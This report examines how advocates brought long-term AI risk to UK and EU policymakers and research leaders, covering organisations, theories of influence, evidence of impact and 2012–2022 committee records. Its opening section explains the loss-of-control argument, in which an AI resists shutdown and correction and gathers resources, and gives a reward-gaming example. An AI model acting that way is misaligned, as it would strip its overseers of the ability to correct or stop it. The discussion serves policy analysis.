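# Bringing long-term AI risk to policymakers and computer-science research leaders in the UK and Europe: strategies and outcomes

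## The risk, the audiences and the organisations

Long-term AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than today's causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Since about 2012, researchers and campaigners in Britain, and later in continental Europe, have tried to persuade UK and European Union policymakers and the leaders of computer science to take it seriously. Those leaders are senior professors, heads of laboratories, learned societies, funders and conference organisers. Whether the advocates are right about AI is a separate question from whether anyone acted because of them, and evidence on one seldom helps answer the other.

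### The argument, and why many computer scientists doubt it

Developers build AI systems by adjusting billions of numerical settings, rather than writing out rules, until the system's outputs score well on some measure, such as the approval of human raters. The measure only approximates what the developers want, so a system can score well without doing what they want. For example, a program trained to earn points in a racing game can learn to circle past one bonus target indefinitely and never finish the race.

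In a game, somebody notices the problem and changes the scoring. Correction becomes harder as systems improve, partly because people cannot easily judge long or difficult work, such as a large piece of software, and may reward output that only looks right. Testing is of limited help because a good result shows how a system behaves in the test, but does not establish how it will behave elsewhere, when it has more freedom and more is at stake.

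Suppose that developers build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and that its goals differ from the ones they intended. The system could pursue almost any goal more effectively if it kept running, kept that goal unchanged and had more money and computing power. A system that plans well would therefore tend to resist shutdown and correction, even without malice or consciousness. Advocates call the result loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people can no longer reliably correct or stop them. The argument that this would lead to catastrophe also assumes that an uncorrected system of this kind would use up or destroy what people need to survive.

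Campaigners usually give a shorter version of the argument. ControlAI's *About Us* page, for example, goes from the claim that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans straight to the conclusion that building superintelligence would risk extinction. Most of the technical dispute is about the steps in between. The same outcome could also come about more slowly, without any system resisting human control. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *About* page lists the gradual handover of important decisions to AI among its extreme risks.

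Many computer scientists have doubted all this, for several separate reasons. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of an Oxford research group that worked on the risk, describes practitioners who doubted that AI safety contained any real science. That objection was reasonable in the early 2010s, when the systems in question did not exist and nobody could experiment on them, but it has weakened as models have improved. Other objections depend less on the state of the technology. Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have in overwhelming amounts. Some expect engineers to fix control problems step by step, as they did with aircraft, and some see no reason why a machine would seek power unless somebody built it to. Others object to the priority the subject receives. They argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms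 that AI already causes and flatters the companies by exaggerating what their products can do. A person can hold this last view and still think the risk is real. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on extreme risks as head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told TIME in 2023 that she almost worried that attention to them had gone too far, at the expense of inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power.

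### How the vocabulary changed

Advocates have described the same concern in different words at different times. The first term was "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in a 2002 paper, three years before he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In Sandberg's account, it covers premature extinction and the loss of humanity's long-term potential. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page uses a narrower definition, a risk that "threatens the existence of our entire species". An inescapable worldwide tyranny would meet only the broader definition.

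The term "long-term" dates from years when very capable AI systems seemed decades away. It had drawbacks for anyone addressing a minister, because it suggested that the matter could wait and brought to mind longtermism, the philosophical view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. It also implied a contrast with "near-term" problems.

 

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, dates British concern about catastrophic risk to around 2012, when companies such as London-based DeepMind began to impress observers. It notes that regulatory discussion at the time dealt with bias and discrimination. Whittlestone co-wrote a paper arguing that dividing risks into near-term and long-term was unhelpful. She told TIME that there are sometimes trade-offs between the two, but that they share many solutions, such as closer scrutiny of technology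 companies.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "long-term" soon sounded out of date. In 2023 the British government adopted "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The phrase refers to a technology rather than a particular harm, so a minister could propose testing frontier models without taking a position on extinction. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. It uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of these models, whose providers have extra duties.

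"Loss of control" is narrower than any of these terms. It names a mechanism, and an official can ask whether tests on present models show signs of it. "Superintelligence" had been in the debate since at least 2014, when Bostrom published a bestseller under that title, and campaigners later returned to it. On its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* page, the Future of Life Institute warns of "uncontrollable superintelligence" and denies any affiliation with longtermism or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience acknowledges drawing on some of effective altruism's ideas but prefers the term "extreme risks", which also include pandemics. CeSIA, a Paris group, tries to show audiences failures that researchers have already demonstrated, and generally leaves out theory such as the orthogonality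 thesis (the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal). Translation into French also complicates the choice of terms, because "safety" is usually *sécurité*, while "security" becomes *sûreté*.

Anyone who counts words in official documents has to allow for these changes. A search for "existential" will miss later passages that use "loss of control" for the same danger, and a search for "frontier" will return a lot of material on cyber attacks and economic competition.

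### Who makes policy in Britain

A British government can usually pass the laws it wants, because it normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of the timetable. Ministers therefore matter most, and they set policy for their departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has led on AI since 2023. Civil servants, who are politically neutral and stay on when governments change, draft the options and consultations that ministers see. Ministers can make much policy without a new law, by funding a programme, instructing officials or creating a body inside a department, as the government did with its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023.

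Legislators outside the government have weaker tools. A select committee is a cross-party group, mostly of backbenchers (members who hold no ministerial or opposition post). It chooses a subject, invites written evidence, questions witnesses in public and publishes a report. The government normally replies to a Commons committee within two months, but it need not accept any recommendation. The unelected House of Lords has its own committees and revises bills in detail. It can delay most bills by about a year, but the Commons can eventually overrule it. Some of its members are scientists, including the cosmologist Martin Rees, who joined in 2005 and co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

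All-party parliamentary groups are much less formal. Members of both Houses form them around a shared interest, and outside organisations may provide the secretariat. The groups can host briefings and publish reports, but they cannot summon witnesses or require the government to reply.

Backbenchers can also introduce bills. Under the Ten Minute Rule, an MP speaks for up to ten minutes in favour of a proposed bill, at a prominent point in the parliamentary day. One opponent may speak for the same length of time, and the House then decides whether to let the MP introduce it. Granting permission does not commit MPs to supporting the bill. These bills seldom become law, because the government controls the debating time they would need, and MPs mostly use them to publicise an issue. The lack of an opponent is therefore weak evidence that the Commons supports a bill.

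### Who makes law in the European Union

EU legislation involves more institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all laws, so anyone who wants to shape the first draft must reach its officials early. The European Parliament and the Council can then both amend the proposal. In the Parliament, which is directly elected, a committee appoints a member as rapporteur to steer the text, and the other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate with that member. In the Council, national governments work out a common position, mostly through diplomats and specialist officials.

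The Council generally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of member states (currently 15 of 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. At least four states representing more than 35 per cent of the population can block a proposal. A few large countries can therefore stop one with an ally or two, so advocates have reason to approach national governments even about EU law.

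Negotiators from Parliament and Council settle their differences in a trilogue, a series of meetings in which the Commission also takes part. The meetings are closed, so outsiders often cannot tell who proposed a compromise or why the others accepted it. Parliament and Council must then formally approve the agreed text.

Much remains undecided after a law is adopted. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. The AI Act also provides for a code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office organises the drafting, and model providers, academics and civil society groups take part. Providers can sign the code as a way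 of showing that they meet their duties. Small organisations with technical staff can do useful work at this stage, though it means attending meetings for months with little press coverage.

### Who can steer machine-learning research

Research agendas in computer science shift when many people change what they fund, supervise, publish or reward, because nobody in the field has a minister's authority. Public funders such as UK Research and Innovation and the European Research Council choose programmes and review panels. Foundations and companies can move faster. Heads of departments and laboratories decide whom to hire and, increasingly, who gets access to expensive computing. Learned societies such as the Royal Society cannot direct anyone's work, but they can convene experts and make a subject more respectable.

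Conferences matter more in machine learning than in most sciences, because researchers publish much of their best work at them. The organisers of a large conference such as NeurIPS select reviewers, define subject areas, approve workshops and set conditions for submission. Even good papers on a new topic may struggle to be accepted if the conference has no suitable reviewers.

Academic funders have a similar bias towards established work. Sandberg observes that they prefer work with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. He describes the remedy as field-building, which involves convincing practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, drawing up research agendas, founding organisations and eventually helping to direct money. FHI's staff therefore began to attend and publish at AI conferences, partly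 to answer the sceptics.

### The main organisations

The organisations that address these audiences use two broad methods, and several combine them. The first is insider advice, given through private briefings, written evidence, secondments or expert appointments, usually without public pressure. The second is public campaigning, in which organisations ask officials or legislators to take an open position and mobilise voters and the press.

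The first organisations were university institutes. FHI drew 60 per cent of its funding up to 2016 from the Oxford Martin School, a university body for interdisciplinary research, and later relied mainly on Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. According to Sandberg, an insider, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded CSER, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* entry.

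Accounts of how the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began differ. GovAI says it was founded at Yale in 2016 and became an Oxford centre in 2018, while Sandberg writes that the political scientist Allan Dafoe established the programme within FHI in 2017. In both accounts, it left Oxford in 2021. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), formerly called Alpenglow, did not come out of a university. It works from Whitehall, London's government district, and offers officials what it calls "extra hands".

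The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and ControlAI work more publicly. FLI's *Finances* page rules out donations from AI companies, including Elon Musk's, although Musk funded the institute's first research grants soon after 2014. ControlAI drafts bills, briefs legislators and makes videos. Built In's *ControlAI* listing gives the group's aim as an international ban on superintelligent AI.

The Future Society is the oldest of the three continental groups in the table. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded and incubated it at Harvard's Kennedy School, according to Our World's *Nicolas Miailhe* profile. Idealist's *The Future Society* listing describes it as an adviser to governments with bases in the United States and Europe. SaferAI works largely through standards, and its founder, Siméon Campos, is a technical expert at CEN-CENELEC, according to SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025) profile. A funding page on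 Manifund, a charitable grants platform, reports that SaferAI has institutional and private backers but does not publish a full list of them.

Some of these groups share a source of money. Tallinn sits on FLI's board. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, he also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported CSER, CLTR and CeSIA. FLI has made a grant to CLTR as well, according to its *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* page. A policymaker who hears the same proposal from several of these groups should therefore hesitate to count each as an independent voice, although shared funding does not show that a donor dictates anyone's position.

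| Organisation | Founded | Base | Usual channel | Main or known funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005; closed 2024 | Oxford | Academic research, conferences, expert advice | Oxford Martin School; later Open Philanthropy |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Cambridge | Academic research | Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors |
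| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | California, Brussels, London, Washington | Grants, policy advocacy, public campaigns | Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer, whose 2021 gift created its endowment |
| The Future Society | 2014 | United States and Europe | Advice to governments | None named in its Idealist listing |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2016 | London and Washington | Research, analysis for governments and companies, fellowships | None named in its public profile; Open Philanthropy was the main later funder of FHI, its former host |
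| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | 2020 | London | Insider advice to officials | Survival and Flourishing Fund; FLI |
| ControlAI | 2023 | London and Washington | Briefings for legislators, draft bills, public campaigns | None named in its public profile |
| SaferAI | 2023 | France | Technical standards, EU code of practice, ratings of AI companies | Institutional and private; no full public list |
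| CeSIA | 2024 | Paris | University teaching, round tables with officials, EU code of practice, online video | Effektiv Spenden, Longview Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund and others |

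## Theories of influence and how to test a claim of it

The organisations in the table above spend their money on activities ranging from private briefings to online videos, partly because they hold different views of what makes officials and researchers act on a warning. Three academic theories cover most of those views, and each implies something different about when engagement should succeed and what evidence a success should leave.

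### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments take up some issues and not others. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his framework as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon distinguished three streams. In the problem stream, people argue about which conditions deserve attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of minister and shifts in public mood. Occasionally a crisis or a new government opens a policy window, a short period in which someone can attach a proposal to a problem while ministers have a reason to act.

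If Kingdon was right, most engagement outside a policy window should produce little visible change. When a window opens, advocates who already have a finished proposal and know the relevant officials should do best, because attention usually moves on before anyone can develop a new one. An investigator should also be able to find the proposal in circulation before the event that made it popular.

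But almost any new policy follows some event that an analyst can then call a policy window. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argued that the approach owes its success to shaky foundations. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, found that most empirical applications engage only superficially with wider policy theory, largely, they argued, because the idea is intuitively appealing and easy to use. A fair test would include similar events after which a prepared proposal made no progress.

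*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by the head of CeSIA, gives a partial example of this. He concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all civil society organisations combined. But in his meetings with ministers' advisers, the conversation did not go beyond cyber attacks, and some advisers asked whether the whole thing was hype. By his account, Mythos opened a policy window for cyber risk but not for loss of control. The evidence is one advocate's recollection, but it fits Kingdon's point that an event does not determine which problem people will see in it.

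### Expert networks

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on international policy, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argued that officials facing a technical problem may not know what their own country's interests are. They then turn to what he called an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. They give officials an interpretation of how the problem works and what would follow from each option. If members take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view can last long after the uncertainty has passed.

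Haas and his co-authors studied subjects such as the ozone layer, whaling and nuclear arms control. To estimate influence, they compared the beliefs and behaviour of policymakers in one country over time, and compared countries where the experts were active with those where they were not. This is better than relying on the experts' own account, although experts may choose to work where governments are already receptive. Haas concluded from a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War that experts could agree only in areas removed from everyday politics. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, noted that most later research had dealt narrowly with groups of scientists and with single cases, which makes it hard to say how often expert networks fail.

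Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI researchers and campaigners, using five conditions for persuasiveness that he took from Cross:

- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The subject involves technical systems and respected data, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.
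- The experts intervene early, or at a technocratic stage.
- They are credible, and more united than their competitors.

Belfield, who worked at CSER, judged that all five conditions broadly held, but expected the period of influence to shrink as positions hardened and the subject became more political. His "AI community" also included people working on bias and autonomous weapons. For loss of control alone, the last condition looks weaker because many computer scientists reject the argument. Agreement inside the network may also mean less than it seems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), which found that close ties and shared jargon give the AI safety community influence but also risk intellectual monoculture.

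In Kingdon's theory, a burst of press attention may open a policy window, whereas in Haas's theory an expert network should have the most influence before the subject becomes a public dispute.

### What researchers want

Neither theory covers the people who build AI systems. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes two ways of changing what they do. Extrinsic measures, such as regulations and institutional policies, constrain researchers or give them incentives, whether or not they agree with the aim. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build safe systems, for example through professional norms, respected messengers, better framing or stigma against harmful work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two more of Baum's suggestions. Advocates can recruit allies whose funding researchers want, such as car manufacturers,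 and persuade researchers to declare publicly that they care about safety, so that later lapses make them uncomfortable.

Baum argued that the two kinds interact, because people react to being told what to do. Dog owners generally obey laws on cleaning up after their dogs, even though the authorities rarely enforce them, but some people believe an American ban on flag burning would lead to more of it in protest. Researchers who resent a safety requirement could similarly look for ways around it. Baum used analogies because hardly anyone had studied the question in AI, but they do suggest a test. If researchers have changed their minds, the new behaviour should continue after a grant ends or a conference drops its requirement.

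Researchers' motives also have to influence their employer. Belfield pointed to the bargaining power that AI specialists had because they were scarce and hard to replace. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. A change in researchers' views can therefore alter corporate policy without involving any government official, at least while the staff are hard to replace.

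### Quiet advice or open campaigning

The case for insider advice follows fairly directly from Haas. Officials can ask naive questions in private, and advisers learn which proposals a department could carry out. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a CSER guide for researchers by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, recommends answering parliamentary calls for evidence, working through brokers such as Alpenglow (now CLTR) and framing proposals in a palatable way. It also suggests showing politicians that a recommendation will not lose them votes. Doing a small job well can lead to larger ones. On this view, an adviser who insisted that officials first accept the risk of extinction might never get a second meeting.

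The head of CeSIA accepts part of this. He writes in his post that purely campaigning organisations can only get so far in international institutions, and that his own group is admitted to technical and diplomatic meetings because people see it as serious. But he worries about what advisers leave out to keep that access. He describes a joint submission that about ten organisations prepared for an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, yet the final text named no specific risk, because its drafters feared that naming one would lead officials to dismiss the rest of the letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

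The case for openness is that officials cannot defend a rule without knowing what it is for, so they may drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Officials may also misread silence. One commenter on the post complained that CeSIA's website did not mention extinction or loss of control, and imagined an official who hears a private warning, looks at the site and concludes that the danger cannot be real. Another commenter, a professional policy advocate, argued that American politicians respond to money and votes, and that advocates have to compete for votes because industry will win on money. ControlAI's campaign rests on the related idea that legislators should hear the extinction argument plainly and take a public position.

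Campaigners still have to show that the public will respond. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. The obvious compromise is for some groups to advise and others to campaign. This works less well if officials see them all as one movement, and their overlapping funders make that more likely.

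The available evidence will not quickly settle whether public campaigns or private advice have more influence. A campaign produces signatures and speeches that anyone can count, but good private advice may leave nothing an outsider can see, so its influence is easy to underrate or exaggerate.

### More research or more advocacy

In his post, the head of CeSIA argues that additional effort should go to advocacy rather than research, because good safety measures already exist and companies do not use them. He cites SaferAI ratings in which the best company scored 35 per cent, while a company that adopted every best practice found in the industry would have scored 59 per cent. He quotes an estimate that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate, and would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. He says that he runs an organisation that does this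 kind of work, and tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

Readers' comments led the author to correct two of his numbers. He had cited an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that strong international enforcement and a slowdown would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 per cent to about 7 per cent. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a much smaller reduction, and the author changed the lower figure to 19 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements, and the size of the revision suggests they are not firm.

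The other correction concerned 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The author had found the word "takeover" in only one of them. A commenter had an AI model read the submissions and counted 108, or 7 per cent, that raised loss of control or something close to it. The author replied that only about nine of the submissions he checked described an existential danger. The concern was therefore rare or almost absent, depending on the definition, and the keyword search could not distinguish between the two.

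The best argument for research is that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, as the author concedes. One commenter pointed out that present tests may not work on systems that keep learning after release, so advocates could win a legal requirement for the wrong test. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst whose view the post summarises, fears that early legislation would lock in a mistaken approach. Richard Ngo, also cited there, warns that raising alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, for example by encouraging people to found new AI companies. Research also gives advocates demonstrations to show policymakers. The author uses an experiment on misaligned AI agents in all his presentations to them, and considers it a substantial improvement on earlier demonstrations.

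He replies that measures such as incident reporting would produce the data needed to tell whether current methods are failing. He adds that when a crisis comes, governments pick up plans that already have advocates. Kingdon's theory is similar, but it also requires somebody to have written a workable plan. Who is right therefore depends on how good the existing proposals are. The ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't measure that, since one good paper can supply material for many briefings.

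The argument for repeating the message has a similar gap. The author concludes that policymakers need to hear the case many times, citing a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Repetition may well help, but the study concerned voters, and a small effect from one conversation does not show that ten conversations with a minister's adviser would have a large one.

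### A ladder of outcomes

The two sides in these disputes often mean different things by "success". It helps to place each claim at one of five levels: access, attention, wording in a document, a binding rule and changed behaviour.

Access means that an advocate got a meeting, a seat on a panel or an invitation to give evidence. It does not establish that anyone listened, because officials meet many people out of courtesy or so they can say they consulted widely. Attention means that an official or legislator has begun to think or talk about the risk. The CeSIA post divides attention into four levels of individual conviction. A commenter proposed eight, separating politicians who are privately concerned from those who have said so on the record. Insiders may bring about private concern without being able to prove it. Even the commenter's top level, a politician who persuades colleagues, comes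 before any government decision.

Wording is easier to document, but it is also easy for a government to concede. According to the post, the American AI Action Plan mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA, a long-advocated safeguard against engineered pathogens, but screening was still not mandatory in mid-2026. A binding rule is harder to adopt, and regulators may not enforce it. The same author thinks the AI Act could produce no meaningful penalties, and points to weak enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Companies may also publish a safety policy without changing how they train or release models.

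The steps need not happen in this order. An accident could lead to a binding rule without any help from advocates, and researchers could change their habits, as Baum hoped, without any rule. For research leaders, the equivalent steps would be an invitation to speak, interest in the topic, a line in a conference's guidelines, a condition of funding or publication, and a change in the research itself.

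Universities have a reason to describe lesser forms of influence generously, because the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of academic research, rewards impact outside academia. In their guide, Rios Rojas and colleagues count outcomes ranging from new skills for the researcher to a new bill in Parliament. They reproduce the summary of CSER's submission for the 2021 assessment, which claimed a "significant effect on UK and international policy". Its examples included a new all-party parliamentary group on future generations and a campaign for a bill, which are real results but not laws. They also admit that impact can be difficult to track or claim credit for.

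### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case. The investigator asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Evidence that is about equally likely either way gives little reason to believe or doubt the claim, even if it looks impressive.

Suppose an adviser suggests an unusual phrase to officials, and the phrase later appears in a government strategy. Before seeing the strategy, an investigator puts the probability that the adviser influenced it at 0.3. If the adviser did influence it, she puts the chance of finding the phrase at 0.6, since officials might have taken the idea and changed the words. If not, she puts the chance at 0.1, since officials might have chosen the phrase on their own.

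The probability that there was influence and the phrase appeared is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The probability that there was no influence but the phrase appeared anyway is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Given that the phrase appeared, the probability of influence is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72.

Now suppose rival advisers had been using the same phrase. Officials could easily have picked it up from them, so the chance of finding it without the first adviser's influence goes up. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed.

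| Chance of the phrase without the adviser's influence | Resulting probability of influence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the phrase is equally likely whether or not the claim of influence is true, so finding it should leave the investigator's estimate unchanged. This matters a good deal in a field where a few organisations share funders, staff and vocabulary.

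The way the investigator searches can have the same effect. Suppose the adviser's report contained ten unusual phrases, each with an independent 0.1 chance of appearing anyway, and the investigator would have counted a match on any of them. The chance of at least one accidental match is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Because a match is almost certain if the adviser had influence and likely even if not, finding one raises the probability of influence only from 0.3 to about 0.40. The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the original example gives 0.40 rather than 0.72.

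Drafting records are usually much better evidence than wording. Suppose that a dated draft lacks the phrase, the adviser then emails it to the official in charge, and the next draft contains it. The probability of finding such a trail might be 0.3 if the adviser had influence, because governments release few drafts, and 0.01 if not. Finding one would raise even the table's 0.39 probability of influence to about 0.95. A draft that contained the phrase before the adviser made contact would refute the part of the claim that credits the adviser with the phrase.

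An adviser can influence a text without making a difference to policy. If three other groups were pressing for the phrase, it might have gone in without the adviser. The CeSIA post quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that several groups' independent testimony can add up to a credible body of expert opinion, and that this makes success hard to attribute. The groups may have mattered jointly even though no single one was necessary. The checklist by Rios Rojas and colleagues prompts researchers to consider what would have happened without their engagement, but answering that requires evidence from officials or from a comparable case, which advocates are badly placed to supply alone.

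### Trials with officials

Experiments can help estimate the starting probability, because they show how often evidence influences officials when researchers choose at random who receives it. The best-known experiments are not about AI.

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told a random selection of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The result is near the top of the ladder, since municipalities changed what they did. It is also about as favourable a case as one could choose, because the letters were simple and cheap, they brought in money, and a mayor could order them.

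Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, randomly assigned offices in the US Congress to a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices afterwards valued research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of it. The trial supports the claim that sustained personal contact can affect legislative wording. Most bills in Congress never become law, however, so the trial is much weaker evidence of influence on enacted law or its effects.

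For *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville gave policymakers and others the results of studies of development programmes. Participants changed their views more when a programme had done better than they expected than when it had done worse, and they took too little account of statistical uncertainty.

An adviser on long-term AI risk has a harder task than any of these researchers had, because the news is bad, the proposed rules would cost powerful companies money, and there is no earlier catastrophe of the same kind to measure. A 10-point effect from tax letters is little reason to expect an equally large one from a briefing on superintelligence. If officials also tend to overlook uncertainty, they may treat a rough guess about extinction as a measurement, and feel misled when they learn how it was made. For much the same reason, Rios Rojas and colleagues advise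 researchers to say clearly when a number is only an estimate.

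## British policy documents and committee records, 2012 to 2022

From 2012 to 2022, British researchers who worried about advanced AI mainly advised policymakers privately. Most of this advice left no public record, but the researchers also published briefs and sent evidence to parliamentary committees. Comparing these documents with what committees and ministers later wrote gives some idea of which arguments they took up.

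The researchers had little standing at first. Around the time of CSER's launch, Price acknowledged to the University of Cambridge that some of the centre's concerns could seem like science fiction. He hoped that an old scientific university could give them "academic respectability".

### The 2014 brief

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (September 2014) treated AI as one of four dangerous technologies, along with synthetic biology, geoengineering and distributed manufacturing, which could let people make weapons without a factory. Seven researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, including Bostrom, Toby Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote the paper.

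The AI section dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think and plan across all the domains that humans can. The researchers warned that a country with a large enough lead in AGI could gain a decisive advantage over all others. They also warned of accidents, because a system more capable than people might do something highly destructive to complete its task.

They also estimated the annual value of insuring against a global catastrophe. The world economy produced about $70 trillion a year, which at a 3 per cent discount rate gave all future economic activity a present value of more than $2,000 trillion. They assumed a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe over the century, or 0.1 per cent a year, that would destroy one tenth of that value. Multiplying the present value by the annual probability and the proportion lost gives $200 billion a year. The 10 per cent estimate,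 the most important number in the calculation, came from participants in a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were already concerned about the subject.

The requests were much milder than the warnings, and a minister could have agreed to most of them without taking a view on AGI. The researchers thought many of the risks were too poorly understood for policies aimed at a specific outcome. They asked governments to include the risks in horizon-scanning projects and risk registers, and to commission an independent review like the Stern Review on the economics of climate change. They also wanted a contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously, and compulsory insurance for research institutes in dangerous fields.

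*Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter published with the 2014 annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser, repeats the brief's phrase "significant and unprecedented" and its examples of bioweapons, geoengineering and AI. Two of the people who wrote the brief also wrote the chapter, so the shared wording is good evidence that they had access to the chief scientist's office but very little evidence that the government agreed with them.

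### One recommendation, claimed twice

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into robotics and AI in 2016. Its report that October was mostly about issues other than long-term risk. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the committee was concerned about bias, wanted AI tools to be predictable and closely scrutinised, and judged that further study should come before regulation. It also recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to draw up principles and advise the government on any regulation needed on "limits to its progression", which is the closest the recommendation came to long-term risk.

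Two universities later claimed credit for it in impact case studies for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF). The University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* credits testimony by Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI, who co-wrote the 2014 brief. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight* states that the committee agreed with a suggestion from Huw Price, who was academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), which studies both short-term and long-term questions about AI. Both case studies cite paragraphs 65 and 73 of the same report, and neither mentions the other university's witness.

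The two accounts are compatible, but they describe the same success, so a tally of the field's successes should count it only once. If either witness had not appeared, the committee could have heard much the same proposal from the other.

Two years later, the government created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body. The University of Cambridge claims that LCFI was partly responsible for the inclusion of AI governance in the new centre's remit, but acknowledges that many organisations were lobbying for such a body. Its main evidence is a testimonial from Cora Govett, a deputy director in the department that designed the centre. She wrote that Stephen Cave, LCFI's executive director, had "heavily shaped" the centre's early programme and "made a real difference" to its design.

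Govett's statement is the best public evidence from the decade that an adviser influenced a British institution, because she was an official who received the advice and could describe what it changed. But she was writing in support of a university's submission, and she did not say whether the centre would have existed without LCFI. The centre also did little about loss of control. Its work included a review of bias in algorithmic decisions and a plan for a market in AI assurance, the checking of AI systems by outside firms. LCFI had argued against separating near-term from long-term risks, so it may not have seen this as a failure, but the centre is weak evidence that warnings about catastrophe had persuaded officials.

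### Evidence to the House of Lords

The Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence heard more directly from the people who had made those warnings. FHI submitted written evidence, and Bostrom testified on 10 October 2017. LCFI again argued for a governance body. CSER also responded to the committee's open call. According to Rios Rojas and colleagues, its researchers drafted the response together in a shared document, set out the evidence in bullet points and assigned follow-up questions to whoever knew the subject best.

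In its April 2018 report, the committee rejected the main argument. Its members had discussed "the prospects of superintelligent machines" but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They focused on matters such as bias, privacy and the market power of large technology companies.

The University of Oxford nevertheless claims credit for two of the committee's recommendations. One was for more funded PhD places in AI, which almost any university would have welcomed, so it is weak evidence of FHI's influence. The other, closer to FHI's concerns, was that applicants for research grants should have to show that they understood how others might misuse their work. FHI and CSER had helped write a report on the malicious use of AI earlier in 2018, and the committee cited it in a footnote. The committee seems to have taken the researchers seriously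 on misuse but not on superintelligence.

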